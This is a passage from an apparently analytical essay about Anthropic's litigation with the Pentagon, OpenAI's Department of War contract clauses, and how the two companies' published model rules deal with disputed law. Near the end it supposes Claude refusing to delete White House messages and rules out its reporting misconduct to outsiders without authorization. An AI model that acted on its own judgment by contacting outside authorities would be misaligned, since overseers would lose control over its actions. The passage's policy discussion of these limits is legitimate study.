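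The ruling may not last. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

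### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had rejected. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after Trump's announcement, quotes the central clause, under which the Department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The Department may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and it must handle private information in line with a list of surveillance laws. On March 2 the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys.

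OpenAI says the contract holds the Department to today's surveillance and weapons laws and policies, even if these later change. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld 2026) examines this claim. The published wording only partly supports it. The wording gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons (January 2023) but refers to others only as "applicable". If the Department dropped a policy requiring human control of some weapon, and no law required such control, the ban on independent use of that weapon would seem to lapse.

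Even if the contract did freeze the statutes, the Office could still change its reading of them. Suppose the Office concluded next year that some kind of bulk monitoring falls outside the 1978 surveillance law. The law itself wouldn't have changed, so OpenAI would have to argue that the Office had misread it. The March addition gives OpenAI a better argument, because it describes the forbidden conduct in ordinary words such as "tracking" and "monitoring". But it also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the government's lawyers could interpret.

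The published clauses don't name anyone to settle such a disagreement. OpenAI has practical ways to act on its own view, since it runs the models on a cloud service, controls the safety software around them, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. If this description is accurate, OpenAI accepted weaker legal language than Anthropic wanted but kept more power to block a use, because Anthropic couldn't control its models after delivering them.

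### Developers' published rules

AI companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to take illegal actions, but they don't specify whose interpretation of the law to follow when people disagree about it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among the many values Claude should weigh. Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process for gaining it is fair, whether it remains subject to courts, elections and similar checks, and whether the people gaining it act openly.

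These tests favor keeping the White House text messages, since deleting them would hide what officials did. But a signed opinion from the Office is also part of an official process, and the constitution has no rule for weighing that against the concern about concealment. The constitution is clearer about how Claude may object. Claude can decline a task and say that it is declining, but for now it should basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization. It could refuse to delete the messages, but it shouldn't e-mail the Archivist about them, though a human official who did that might have whistleblower protection.

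Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. The constitution may therefore not fully apply to Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security agencies.
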